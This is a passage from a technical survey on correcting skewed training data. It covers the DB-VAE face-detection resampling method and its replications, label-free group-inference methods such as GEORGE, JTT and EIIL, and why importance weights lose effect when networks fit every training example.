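$L_y$ is the usual classification loss, $\hat x$ is the reconstructed image, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the terms. $I(y)$ is 1 for faces and 0 for everything else. For a picture without a face, the program blocks the gradients from the decoder and the latent variables, so it trains only the classifier. Otherwise the latent variables would also have to describe the negative examples, which are pictures of non-human objects whose rarity does not matter here.

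### The resampling rule

At the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, the program feeds all the training faces through the encoder. It builds a separate histogram $\hat Q_i$ for each latent variable and then draws each face $x$ with probability

$$W(x) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\hat Q_i(z_i(x)) + \alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. When it is very large, all faces are equally likely to be sampled. The histograms need updating every epoch because the encoder is still changing, and in the first epoch they come from an untrained network.

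Suppose there is only one latent variable, and a common face falls in a bin with 40% of the faces while a rare one falls in a bin with 1%.

| α | Common face, 1/(0.4 + α) | Rare face, 1/(0.01 + α) | Odds of drawing the rare face over the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 9.09 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.49 | 90.9 | 36.5 |

At the smaller $\alpha$, the 1% bin supplies almost as many training examples as the 40% bin. If a face is equally rare on a second variable, its odds are squared, to about 21 at the larger $\alpha$ and 1,329 at the smaller.

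The publicly available code for the DB-VAE, a completed exercise from the introductory deep-learning course MIT 6.S191 (2021), uses a different rule. It has 100 latent variables with ten bins each, uses the encoder's means instead of random draws, and gives each face the largest of its 100 weights instead of their product. Suppose that 1% of faces are rare on each of 100 independent variables. Under the product rule with $\alpha = 0$, the faces that are rare on one variable, say skin tone, would make up 10% of the training examples. But 63% of all faces are rare on at least one variable, and the maximum rule gives all of them a high weight, so the share with the rare skin tone rises from 1% to no more than 1.6%.

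### A density ratio with a uniform target

With $\alpha = 0$ and one latent variable, the rule is ordinary importance weighting. With ten bins, a face in a bin with frequency $f$ gets a weight proportional to $0.1/f$. This is a density ratio in which the training distribution is the histogram and the target distribution puts 10% of faces in every bin. A positive $\alpha$ turns it into the relative density ratio, whose denominator is a mixture of target and training data. In this example, the mixture has equal parts of each when $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 1% target data when $\alpha = 0.001$.

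The method needs no target sample because it assumes a target distribution, one that is uniform over the latent variables. Amini and colleagues defend this choice on grounds of fairness. They call a classifier fair if its decision would not change when it also received the sensitive factors, and they argue that roughly uniform training data promote equal accuracy at both extremes of each factor. But no population of users is uniform over a neural network's latent variables, so the weighted loss does not estimate the model's loss in deployment.

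Sampling uniformly across a latent variable does not necessarily give each group an equal share of the draws. Suppose one latent variable follows a standard normal distribution, as the penalty encourages, and the 10% of faces with dark skin occupy its upper tail, above 1.28. If the histogram runs from −3 to 3, uniform sampling gives these faces 29% of the draws. If a few outliers extend the range to −4 to 4, the share rises to 34%. Rescaling the variable nonlinearly can also change the share.

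The uniform target also treats every learned factor as equally important, whether it is skin tone or background colour, which can be harmful. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, a 2025 study which used four data sets of images and text, found that resampling by some groupings improved fairness, while resampling by others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between groups.

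Making many variables uniform at once would greatly reduce the effective sample size. For one normally distributed variable and ten bins from −3 to 3, fully uniform weights reduce it to 24% of the data. For ten such independent variables, they reduce it to less than one millionth. The weights in the face experiment were milder. Amini and colleagues show one batch drawn with their method, in which the mean sampling probability was 1.03 × 10⁻⁴. The expected value of this mean is the sum of the squared probabilities, whose inverse is the effective sample size, so the batch suggests an effective sample size of roughly 9,700 out of 160,000 training faces.

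### Why separate histograms miss combinations

The method uses a separate histogram for each latent variable because a joint histogram of 100 variables would be almost entirely empty. Multiplying the separate histograms gives the joint distribution only if the variables are independent. If two variables both track skin tone, the product includes skin tone twice, and a face that should be 40 times as likely to be sampled as a common one becomes 1,600 times as likely.

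The opposite error is to overlook a rare combination of common traits. Suppose a data set is 49% light-skinned women, 49% dark-skinned men, 1% dark-skinned women and 1% light-skinned men. Half the faces are female and half are dark-skinned. If the encoder has one variable for gender and one for skin tone, both histograms are flat, so every face gets the same weight and the two small groups stay at 1% each.

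Skewed data also make it harder to learn separate factors. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) trained VAEs on handwritten digits in which each digit always had the same colour. Shown a digit in a new colour, some standard models reconstructed it with the wrong shape or colour, following the pairing in the training data. The researchers separated the two factors by adding 600 labelled examples for a training set of 60,000. This is far less than full annotation, but someone still has to name the factors.

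### The test on parliamentarians

Amini and colleagues used 400,000 images, half of them celebrity faces from CelebA and half pictures without people, and kept 20% for validation. They trained each model five times and tested the detectors on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which has photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, with similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin.

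| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Variance across the four groups | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 95.13 | 28.84 | 5.4 |
| α = 0.1 | 95.84 | 25.43 | 5.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 96.47 | 18.08 | 4.3 |
| α = 0.01 | 97.13 | 9.49 | 3.1 |
| α = 0.001 | 97.36 | 9.43 | 3.1 |

The share of missed faces fell by almost half, from 4.87% to 2.64%. Accuracy on dark-skinned men rose significantly but stayed below accuracy on light-skinned men, which was the highest of the four groups and hardly changed. Amini and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small number of dark-skinned men in the training data, which resampling cannot increase.

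The model without debiasing also lacked the decoder and latent variables, so comparing it with the other four models doesn't isolate the effect of resampling. Learning to reconstruct faces might itself improve a detector. However, the other four models all had a decoder, and among them the variance still fell from 25.43 to 9.43 as $\alpha$ decreased, so resampling probably accounts for most of the improvement.

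"Accuracy" here means a hit rate, because every photograph contains a face. The researchers moved windows of several sizes across each photograph and counted a success if the network found a face in any of them. A network that reported a face in every window would therefore score 100% in all four groups, with zero variance.

The test also favours the method because the benchmark measures skin tone and gender, both of which the network had learned. When the researchers varied single latent variables and decoded the results, the faces changed in skin tone, gender, age, hair and head angle. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about factors that the encoder misses. The ten faces with the highest sampling probability had darker skin but also hats, glasses, shadows and tilted heads. It is unknown whether the extra training on hats and tilted heads helped, because the benchmark's photographs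 of parliamentarians are alike in pose, lighting and expression.

### Independent tests

Later work extended the approach to other tasks. *Reducing Word Embedding Bias Using Learned Latent Structure* (Mishra, 2020) adapted it to word embeddings, which represent words as numbers. *Capsa* (2023), a software framework for measuring risks in neural networks that Amini co-developed, combines a VAE with histograms to find under-represented faces in CelebA. Independent tests of the DB-VAE itself have had mixed results.

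*De-biasing a Facial Detection System Using VAE* (Kandge, Kandge and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to a replication and used the same parliamentarians. The team trained on the course's 110,000 images and, separately, on about 300,000 images they had collected themselves. With both datasets, the DB-VAE did better than a plain network in all four groups. But its overall accuracy was only about 71% and 79%, well below the 95% that Amini and colleagues got without debiasing. This suggests that debiasing helps, but it is little evidence of how much it would help a good detector.

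*Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores* (Derman, 2021) used the course code to classify faces as male or female. The table gives accuracy on a separate test set of 2,736 photographs, before and after cropping them to the face.

| Group | Plain network, full image | DB-VAE, full image | Plain network, cropped | DB-VAE, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned men | 75.6% | 70.1% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
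| Light-skinned women | 35.1% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Dark-skinned men | 87.6% | 89.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Dark-skinned women | 60.9% | 31.1% | 47.1% | 25.8% |

Accuracy on dark-skinned women roughly halved. On validation images from the same source as the training data, the DB-VAE was slightly more accurate than the plain network (95.9% against 95.2%), so ordinary validation would not have revealed the harm. Derman applied the reconstruction loss only to images of women, so the latent variables never learned to describe men. He concluded that the main problems in this data set were lighting, pose, expression, and hair or sunglasses covering the face, rather than skin colour. His results are also inconsistent, because he gives an overall accuracy of 49.2% for the DB-VAE on full images, but his group figures imply 58.9%.

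In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition*, Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks (2023) adapted the course code to eight facial expressions. Happiness made up 27.5% of their 32,900 images and contempt 0.4%. Over ten runs, the average of the eight class accuracies rose from 35.6% to 38.0%, while overall accuracy fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. Recognition of disgust improved from 21.5% to 34.1% and of contempt from zero to 6.9%, but that of neutral faces fell from 40.7% to 33.9%. They kept most of the original settings, though they knew these were not the best for their smaller data set.

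In that experiment the under-represented groups were the labels, so class weights would have been easy to compute. Amigo Galán and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. Amini, Kandge and Derman also did not compare the DB-VAE with weights based on true group labels, so how much is lost by doing without labels remains unmeasured.

When group labels are available, simple balancing is a strong baseline for such a comparison. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that cutting every group to the same size came within 1.7 points, on average, of a more complex method that directly minimises the loss of the worst group. All the methods in that study, including those that train without group labels, needed group labels in the validation set to choose their settings, and all did worse when the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead.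 Choosing $\alpha$ for the DB-VAE presents the same difficulty. Amini and colleagues could see that 0.001 gave the smallest variance because the parliamentarians' photographs were labelled by skin tone and gender.

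## What other label-free methods find the groups to rebalance?

The DB-VAE learns whatever factors help to reconstruct an image, whether or not they affect the classifier's accuracy. Two other families of methods start from the classifier. One clusters the representations inside a trained network and balances the clusters. The other gives more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong.

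### GEORGE: clustering a classifier's representations

Class labels are often too coarse to show where a model fails. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model did substantially worse on patients without a chest drain, the common treatment. Detection matters most for these patients, but the labels recorded only whether a lung had collapsed. The paper's method, GEORGE, first estimates such hidden subclasses and then trains on them.

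GEORGE first trains a standard classifier and records the activations of its second-to-last layer for every training image. It then compresses these activations to a few dimensions and clusters them separately within each class. Standard algorithms such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, often missed small clusters, which rare subclasses tend to form. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary, then filters out the spurious ones. It sets the number of clusters automatically, using a measure of how well they separate.

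The second step trains a new classifier by group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), with the clusters as groups. Group DRO minimises the largest average loss of any group:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f) = \min_f \max_{q} \sum_g q(g)\, R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on group $g$, and $q$ ranges over all possible group shares. This is importance weighting for the least favourable target distribution. In practice the program multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta R_g}$ after every batch, with a small constant $\eta$, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Groups with a high loss therefore gain weight as training goes on.

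GEORGE works only if the hidden subclasses form separate clusters in the network's representations. Sohoni and colleagues argue that this is likely for the subclasses that matter. If two subclasses of one class had identically distributed representations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, because its prediction depends only on the representation. A gap in accuracy therefore implies some separation, though not always enough for a clustering algorithm to find the boundary. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair, and blond men were the rare subclass. The best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of its members.

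Worst-group accuracy still rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. With the true subclass labels, Group DRO reached 89.3% on CelebA. When the researchers instead clustered representations from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 87.3%, and the matching cluster was 93% blond men. On the other data sets, these representations worked less well than the classifier's own.

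GEORGE also found a subclass that nobody had labelled. In 70% of runs on a skin-cancer data set, one cluster of benign lesions consisted mostly of cases that had needed a biopsy. The standard classifier's area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied cases, and rebalancing barely changed the score on those cases, to 0.876. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subclasses that a model classifies poorly because they are rare from those that are hard because they resemble another class, and extra weight can help only with the first problem.

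### Hierarchical k-means for pretraining images

Clustering can also balance data that have no class labels, such as web images for pretraining vision models. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) use an existing network to represent each image as a vector. They apply k-means to these vectors, then to the resulting cluster centres, and so on for several levels. To draw a training set, they divide the target number of images evenly among the top-level clusters, then divide each cluster's share evenly among its subclusters, and so on down to the individual images.

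A single round of k-means would reproduce much of the skew, because the algorithm places more centres where the data are denser. With many centres in $d$ dimensions, the density of centres is proportional to $p(x)^{d/(d+2)}$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the data. If $d$ is 10 and photographs of one subject are 100 times as dense as those of another, the first subject's centres are still 46 times as dense. Each further round clusters the previous round's centres and applies the exponent again, so after four rounds the ratio is about 9.

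Like the DB-VAE, this method aims at a uniform target, here over the embedding space. It assumes that distance in that space reflects differences worth balancing, since two kinds of image get separate shares only if the embedding network places them far apart. Vo and colleagues applied it to 743 million web images and obtained features that outperformed those from uncurated data and matched or outperformed those from manually curated data. Meta's researchers later used the method to select about 1.7 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion for DINOv3 (2025), a vision model with 7 billion parameters, and combined them with images from other sources. Good results on general vision tasks do not show whether any particular under-represented group benefited.

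### Learning from a first model's errors

The second family assumes that a network learns the spurious cue first. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain that standard training favours a cue that is strongly correlated with the label and relatively easy to learn. In Waterbirds most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and the background is easier to recognise than the bird. A network that has trained only briefly is therefore usually right when the background matches the bird and often wrong when it does not, so its errors point to the minority groups. (Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as an impossibility theorem in a later section shows.)

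*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks at the same time, one of them deliberately biased. If the biased network gives the correct label a probability $p$, its loss is $(1-p^{\kappa})/\kappa$, with a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 0.7$, an example at $p = 0.9$ counts at 93% of its usual strength and one at $p = 0.1$ at 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network trains with the weights

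$$W(x,y) = \frac{\ell_B(x,y)}{\ell_B(x,y)+\ell_D(x,y)},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network. Suppose the two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 for a landbird on land, and 0.10 and 0.40 for a waterbird on land. The weights are then 0.13 and 0.72.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) is simpler. It trains a standard network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on all the data, with each example in this error set repeated $\lambda$ times. The first network's training has to stop at the right time. On Waterbirds, final accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range. With too much training, a network can fit every example and leave the error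 set empty.

After JTT had selected images from Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to see which ones it had picked. Their figures imply that the error set contained about 257 of the 4,795 training images. The last column of the table shows what the second network would train on if $\lambda$ were 100.

| Group | Share of training images | Share of error set | Share after upweighting, λ = 100 |
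|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% | 13% |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the background is a reliable guide. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies them because waterbirds in general are rare in the data. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT's performance therefore depends mainly on how many images each group contributes, which makes it in effect a noisy form of group reweighting.

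The error set must also stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every ten epochs from the second network's errors, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

The assumption about easy cues held less well for MultiNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set, and JTT raised its accuracy by 4.7 points, against 14.1 points on Waterbirds. Across four data sets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and Group DRO with true labels. It also lowered average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

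Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel published in 2021, also starts from a standard model. It keeps that model fixed and divides the training data into two "environments" in which the model is miscalibrated in opposite directions. For each environment $e$ it computes

$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s} R_e(s\,f)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in the environment, $f$ is the model's output before conversion to a probability, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The measure is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. EIIL assigns examples to environments so as to make it as large as possible.

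Suppose a model predicts digits from their colour alone, with 90% confidence, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The measure is zero on the whole data set. If the examples where colour agrees with the label go into one environment and the rest into another, the measure rises to 0.05 in the first and 3.9 in the second. A second model is then trained on the two environments, using either Group DRO or a method that penalises reliance on features whose relation to the label differs between environments. The division is useful only if the first model relied on the spurious cue. If it had relied on the digit's shape, the examples it got wrong would be odd or mislabelled digits.

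### Group labels in the validation set

As with α in the DB-VAE, researchers usually use validation-set group labels to choose the settings of these three methods, such as stopping times and upweighting factors. Liu and colleagues tested how much the results depend on those labels by choosing settings based on average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
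|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Sohoni and colleagues chose their settings without group labels and measured worst-group accuracies of 63.3% and 40.3% for standard training, and 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE. JTT, when also tuned without validation group labels, was about as accurate on the worst group as their standard training. GEORGE therefore does better than JTT when no group labels are available, which reverses the usual ranking of the two methods, although the experimental set-ups differed.

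JTT needs few labelled validation images. On Waterbirds, it did as well with 119 as with the full validation set, but its worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0% with half that number. Someone must also already know which cue to label, which is a harder requirement to meet. A developer who has these labels could also train on them directly, for example by refitting only the network's last layer.

Published comparisons can list a method as label-free even when its settings were tuned with group labels. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, list JTT and EIIL among the methods that do not require group labels, but note that both choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In their comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.8% for JTT and 77.2% for EIIL, and on CelebA the two were almost equal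 (81.5% and 81.7%).

Han and Zou blame inaccurate group inference for the remaining gap to methods that use group labels. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 89.9% with the true groups and 77.2% with groups inferred by EIIL. Their own method, GIC, looks for an attribute that predicts the label well in the training data but relates to it differently in a second data set. This step needs no group labels, but the second data set provides similar information. In their main experiments, they used the validation set as the second data set. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so comparing it with the training data reveals which cue is spurious.

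### How accurate are inferred groups?

Two papers from 2026 give very different impressions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately made the task hard. Most of their data sets had 1,000 images for training and validation combined, with only ten in each minority group. They inferred groups with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which maps the features that influenced each prediction and then clusters the maps. They did not test GEORGE, JTT or EIIL.

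SpRAy produced no usable group labels for four of the nine data set versions. Among the other five, its labels were nearly perfect for simple synthetic squares and worst for smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark as the cue, where only six of the 30 images it placed in one minority group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers got these labels by drawing the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which cue they were looking for.

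A correction can be useful even at a precision of 20%. Worst-group images made up 19% of JTT's error set on Waterbirds and 19% of GEORGE's best cluster for waterbirds on land. But those methods had 56 such images to find, whereas Delzer and Bender's groups had ten. On tissue images from two hospitals, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true labels and 38.6% with inferred ones, compared with 42.1% for the uncorrected model. On the smiling faces, inferred labels did better, with 40.8% against 4.8% for true labels. Such swings are likely when the validation set has two images per minority group, because accuracy on each of those groups can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

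*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a method called D2CP. The method uses an image-generating diffusion model to break each image into a set of concepts, then trains a simple classifier on them. It treats the concepts that most strongly drive the classifier's decisions in both classes as the suspected cue, labels each image by whether it has that cue, and runs Group DRO on the resulting groups. On each of four benchmarks, its worst-group accuracy was 0.2 to 2.7 points below that of the best method that uses group labels.

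Most of the figures for competing methods come from the original papers, which did not all use the same network, so the comparison is not controlled. Zhao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, training a reduced version of their method with random, inferred and true cue labels. Worst-group accuracy was, in that order, 75.3%, 83.3% and 90.4% on Waterbirds, and 68.5%, 88.7% and 89.8% on CelebA. Inferred labels therefore gave about half of the gain that true labels gave over random ones on Waterbirds, and nearly all of it on CelebA, even though D2CP assigned the correct gender to only half of the blond men in the CelebA training set. Zhao and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised with respect to groups, but they too chose the final version of each network by validation worst-group accuracy.

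### How many cues do the benchmarks contain?

Each of the four benchmarks has a single annotated cue with two values.

| Benchmark | Task | Annotated cue | Smallest training group | D2CP, worst group | Best method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | land or water background | 56 of 4,795 | 90.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
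| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | 196 of 2,276 | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green | 231 of 50,000 | 92.0% | 94.3% |

With one such cue, each class splits into two groups, which D2CP separates by applying a threshold to a single score. Three independent cues would create 16 groups in a two-class task, and one yes-or-no label per image could not tell them apart. JTT puts all errors into one set and weights them equally, whichever cue caused them. A later section describes tests with two cues.

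Delzer and Bender's data sets also have one designated cue each. Among the benchmarks in this section, CivilComments comes closest to an exception. It is a set of online comments in which mentions of eight demographic identities correlate with toxicity. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on it from 57.4% to 69.3%, close to Group DRO's 69.9%. But Liu and colleagues note that just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as Group DRO, so the result is weak evidence that JTT can find eight cues.

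Real images contain more cues than their annotations record. In Delzer and Bender's hair-colour data, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. In their tissue images, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Hair length caused most of GIC's gender errors on CelebA. Of the errors Han and Zou examined, 92% were short-haired women classed as men. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) searched a trained CelebA classifier for spurious concepts without group labels. None of the concepts they found had a correlation above 0.4 with annotated gender, but suppressing the top-ranked ones still raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points. Some of these concepts may be real biases that the annotators did not record, but worst-group accuracy cannot confirm this because it is computed only over the annotated groups.

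## Do weights still matter when a network fits every training example?

Every method so far assumes that changing the weights changes what the model learns. This is a safe assumption for a small model, which has to make some errors, because the weights determine which examples it gets wrong. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift between groups.

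Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter when a network fits every training example. They trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They repeated the training with 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classed as dogs. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs that number had no clear relation to the weights.

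The networks also largely agreed on individual images. Each weighting's label for a test image was the majority vote of nine networks. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave an image the same label, compared with 78% of individual networks that differed only in their random starting point. Voting removes some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they make a large effect of the weights unlikely.

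The weights may have had little effect because cats and dogs are distinct, so the right answer for each photograph does not depend on the weights. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. With that much noise, an ideal classifier would assign every image to the favoured class once the ratio of the weights exceeded 19:1. The network memorised the flipped labels instead, and the weights again had little effect.

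L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs, but this disappeared when the researchers removed the normalisation. They could not explain why it helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no difference.

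### Why the effect fades

Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for an example and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive when the network is right. Under an exponential loss, a weight $w$ only shifts the margin:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, behaves the same way at large margins. In the running example, each minority comparison has nine times the weight of a majority one, which is equivalent to shifting its margin by log 9, or about 2.2. That shift is large for a margin of 3 but negligible for a margin of 100, and margins keep growing during training because a network that classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss further by scaling up its scores.

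Suppose there is one majority example at $x=-1$ and one minority example at $x=+1$, and the score is $R(x-b)$. The boundary between the classes is at $b$, and $R$ is the slope of the score. With a weight of 9 on the minority example, the loss is

$$9\,e^{-R(1-b)} + e^{-R(1+b)}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } b = -\frac{\log 9}{2R}.$$

At $R=2$ the boundary is at −0.55, well towards the majority example. It moves to −0.11 at $R=10$ and −0.011 at $R=100$, approaching the midpoint. The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side, and it depends on where the examples are but not on their weights.

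Soudry and colleagues proved that linear classifiers trained without importance weights approach the maximum-margin boundary when a straight boundary can separate the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the proof to weighted training and showed that neural networks with very weak regularisation reach the same maximum margin whatever the importance weights.

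In linear models, the boundary approaches the midpoint very slowly. The slope grows like the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from $R=10$ to $R=20$ in the example takes about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as many steps. The weights still have some effect after any finite run. This effect matters only if test examples fall in the narrow strip between the weighted boundary and the midpoint.

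Weights also affect training speed. Xu and colleagues found that a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary sooner when the large weights fall on examples near that boundary. If no boundary separates all the data, the weights keep their full effect on the part that the model cannot separate. Weighting changed the simple reward model in the first section because no value of its single bonus for longer answers could fit every comparison. A reward model large enough to memorise individual comparisons could fit them all, and the effect of the weights might then fade.

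Skew still does harm when a network fits every training example. Xu and colleagues' bound on a network's error in the target distribution includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}/\gamma$, where $w$ is the density ratio and $\gamma$ is a margin. For the company, the numerator is 1.67, so its network would need a margin 1.67 times as large to keep this term as small as it would be without skew.

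### Early stopping and regularisation

Early stopping ends training before the scores become large, and an L2 penalty limits their size. Both keep $R$ finite, so the weights still affect the boundary. In the example, a penalty that holds $R$ at 2 puts the boundary at −0.55, while a weaker one that lets $R$ reach 10 puts it at −0.11. The size of the correction therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the density ratio. Byrd and Lipton object that this gives developers no principled way to set either the penalty or the stopping time. In practice, developers tune both on validation data, which must represent the target distribution or have group labels.

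Byrd and Lipton also tested weights as a correction for label shift, using all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The weights improved accuracy on the shifted test data early in training, but the benefit then faded, over as many as 200 epochs in some networks. Lipton, Wang and Smola had trained for only 10 epochs in their label-shift experiments, so they stopped while the weights still helped.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader negative result that covers methods that change the weights during training, including Group DRO, as long as each weight converges to a nonzero value. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with a squared loss, each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label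 exactly, so the weights change the path to that solution but not the solution itself. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), standard training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

For very wide neural networks, weighted and standard training provably give almost identical predictions. Regularisation changes this only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the regularised network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of standard training by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

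These theorems assume that training continues indefinitely, and very wide networks may learn differently from ordinary ones. Zhai and colleagues accept that reweighting with early stopping beats standard training on some easier tasks, but they cite benchmarks of real applications where reweighting brought no significant gain. They also cite an earlier finding that Group DRO without regularisation eventually does as badly as standard training. The Group DRO gains in the previous section therefore probably depended on regularisation or on when training stopped.

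### A loss that keeps the weights

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They replace it with a loss that falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ at large margins. With $\alpha=1$, the loss in the two-point example becomes

$$\frac{9}{R(1-b)} + \frac{1}{R(1+b)}.$$

The slope $R$ now divides both terms equally, so it does not affect the best boundary, which stays at $b=-0.5$ however long training continues.

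The researchers compared this polynomial loss with cross-entropy on two image tasks. The first was to classify hair colour after training on 2% of the CelebA training set, a subset whose smallest group, out of four, had 33 images. The second was to tell cats from dogs after training on ten times as many cats as dogs. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets. "Stronger" weights are the ordinary weights squared for CelebA and raised to the power 1.5 for the cats and dogs.

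| Training | Weights | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a perfect fit | None | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| To a perfect fit | Ordinary | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| To a perfect fit | Stronger | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Stopped early | Ordinary | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
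| Stopped early | Stronger | 85.1% | 85.9% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

Once the network fit every training example, weights helped the polynomial loss but not cross-entropy. The practical gain is smaller than the theory might suggest. A network trained with cross-entropy and ordinary weights, but stopped early, did better on CelebA than one trained to a perfect fit with the polynomial loss, and almost as well on the cat and dog images. It is unclear how much the weights contributed to the early-stopping results, because the comparison includes no unweighted network that stopped early.

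The stronger weights come from a theorem about two clusters, one with $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other. Wang and colleagues proved that if the clusters are far enough apart, a linear classifier trained with the polynomial loss and a minority weight of about $\tau^3$ has a low error on balanced test data. With severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. For a 9:1 imbalance, $\tau^3$ is 729, whereas ordinary importance weighting would use 9. The larger weight is meant to keep the gradients from the two classes in balance during training. It is not a density ratio, so the weighted loss no longer estimates the target risk.

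### Repeating examples and dropping them

Repeating an example nine times, instead of giving it a weight of 9, also leaves the maximum-margin boundary unchanged because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the copies lie exactly on top of the original point. The effect of oversampling therefore fades in the same way as the effect of weighting if training continues long enough.

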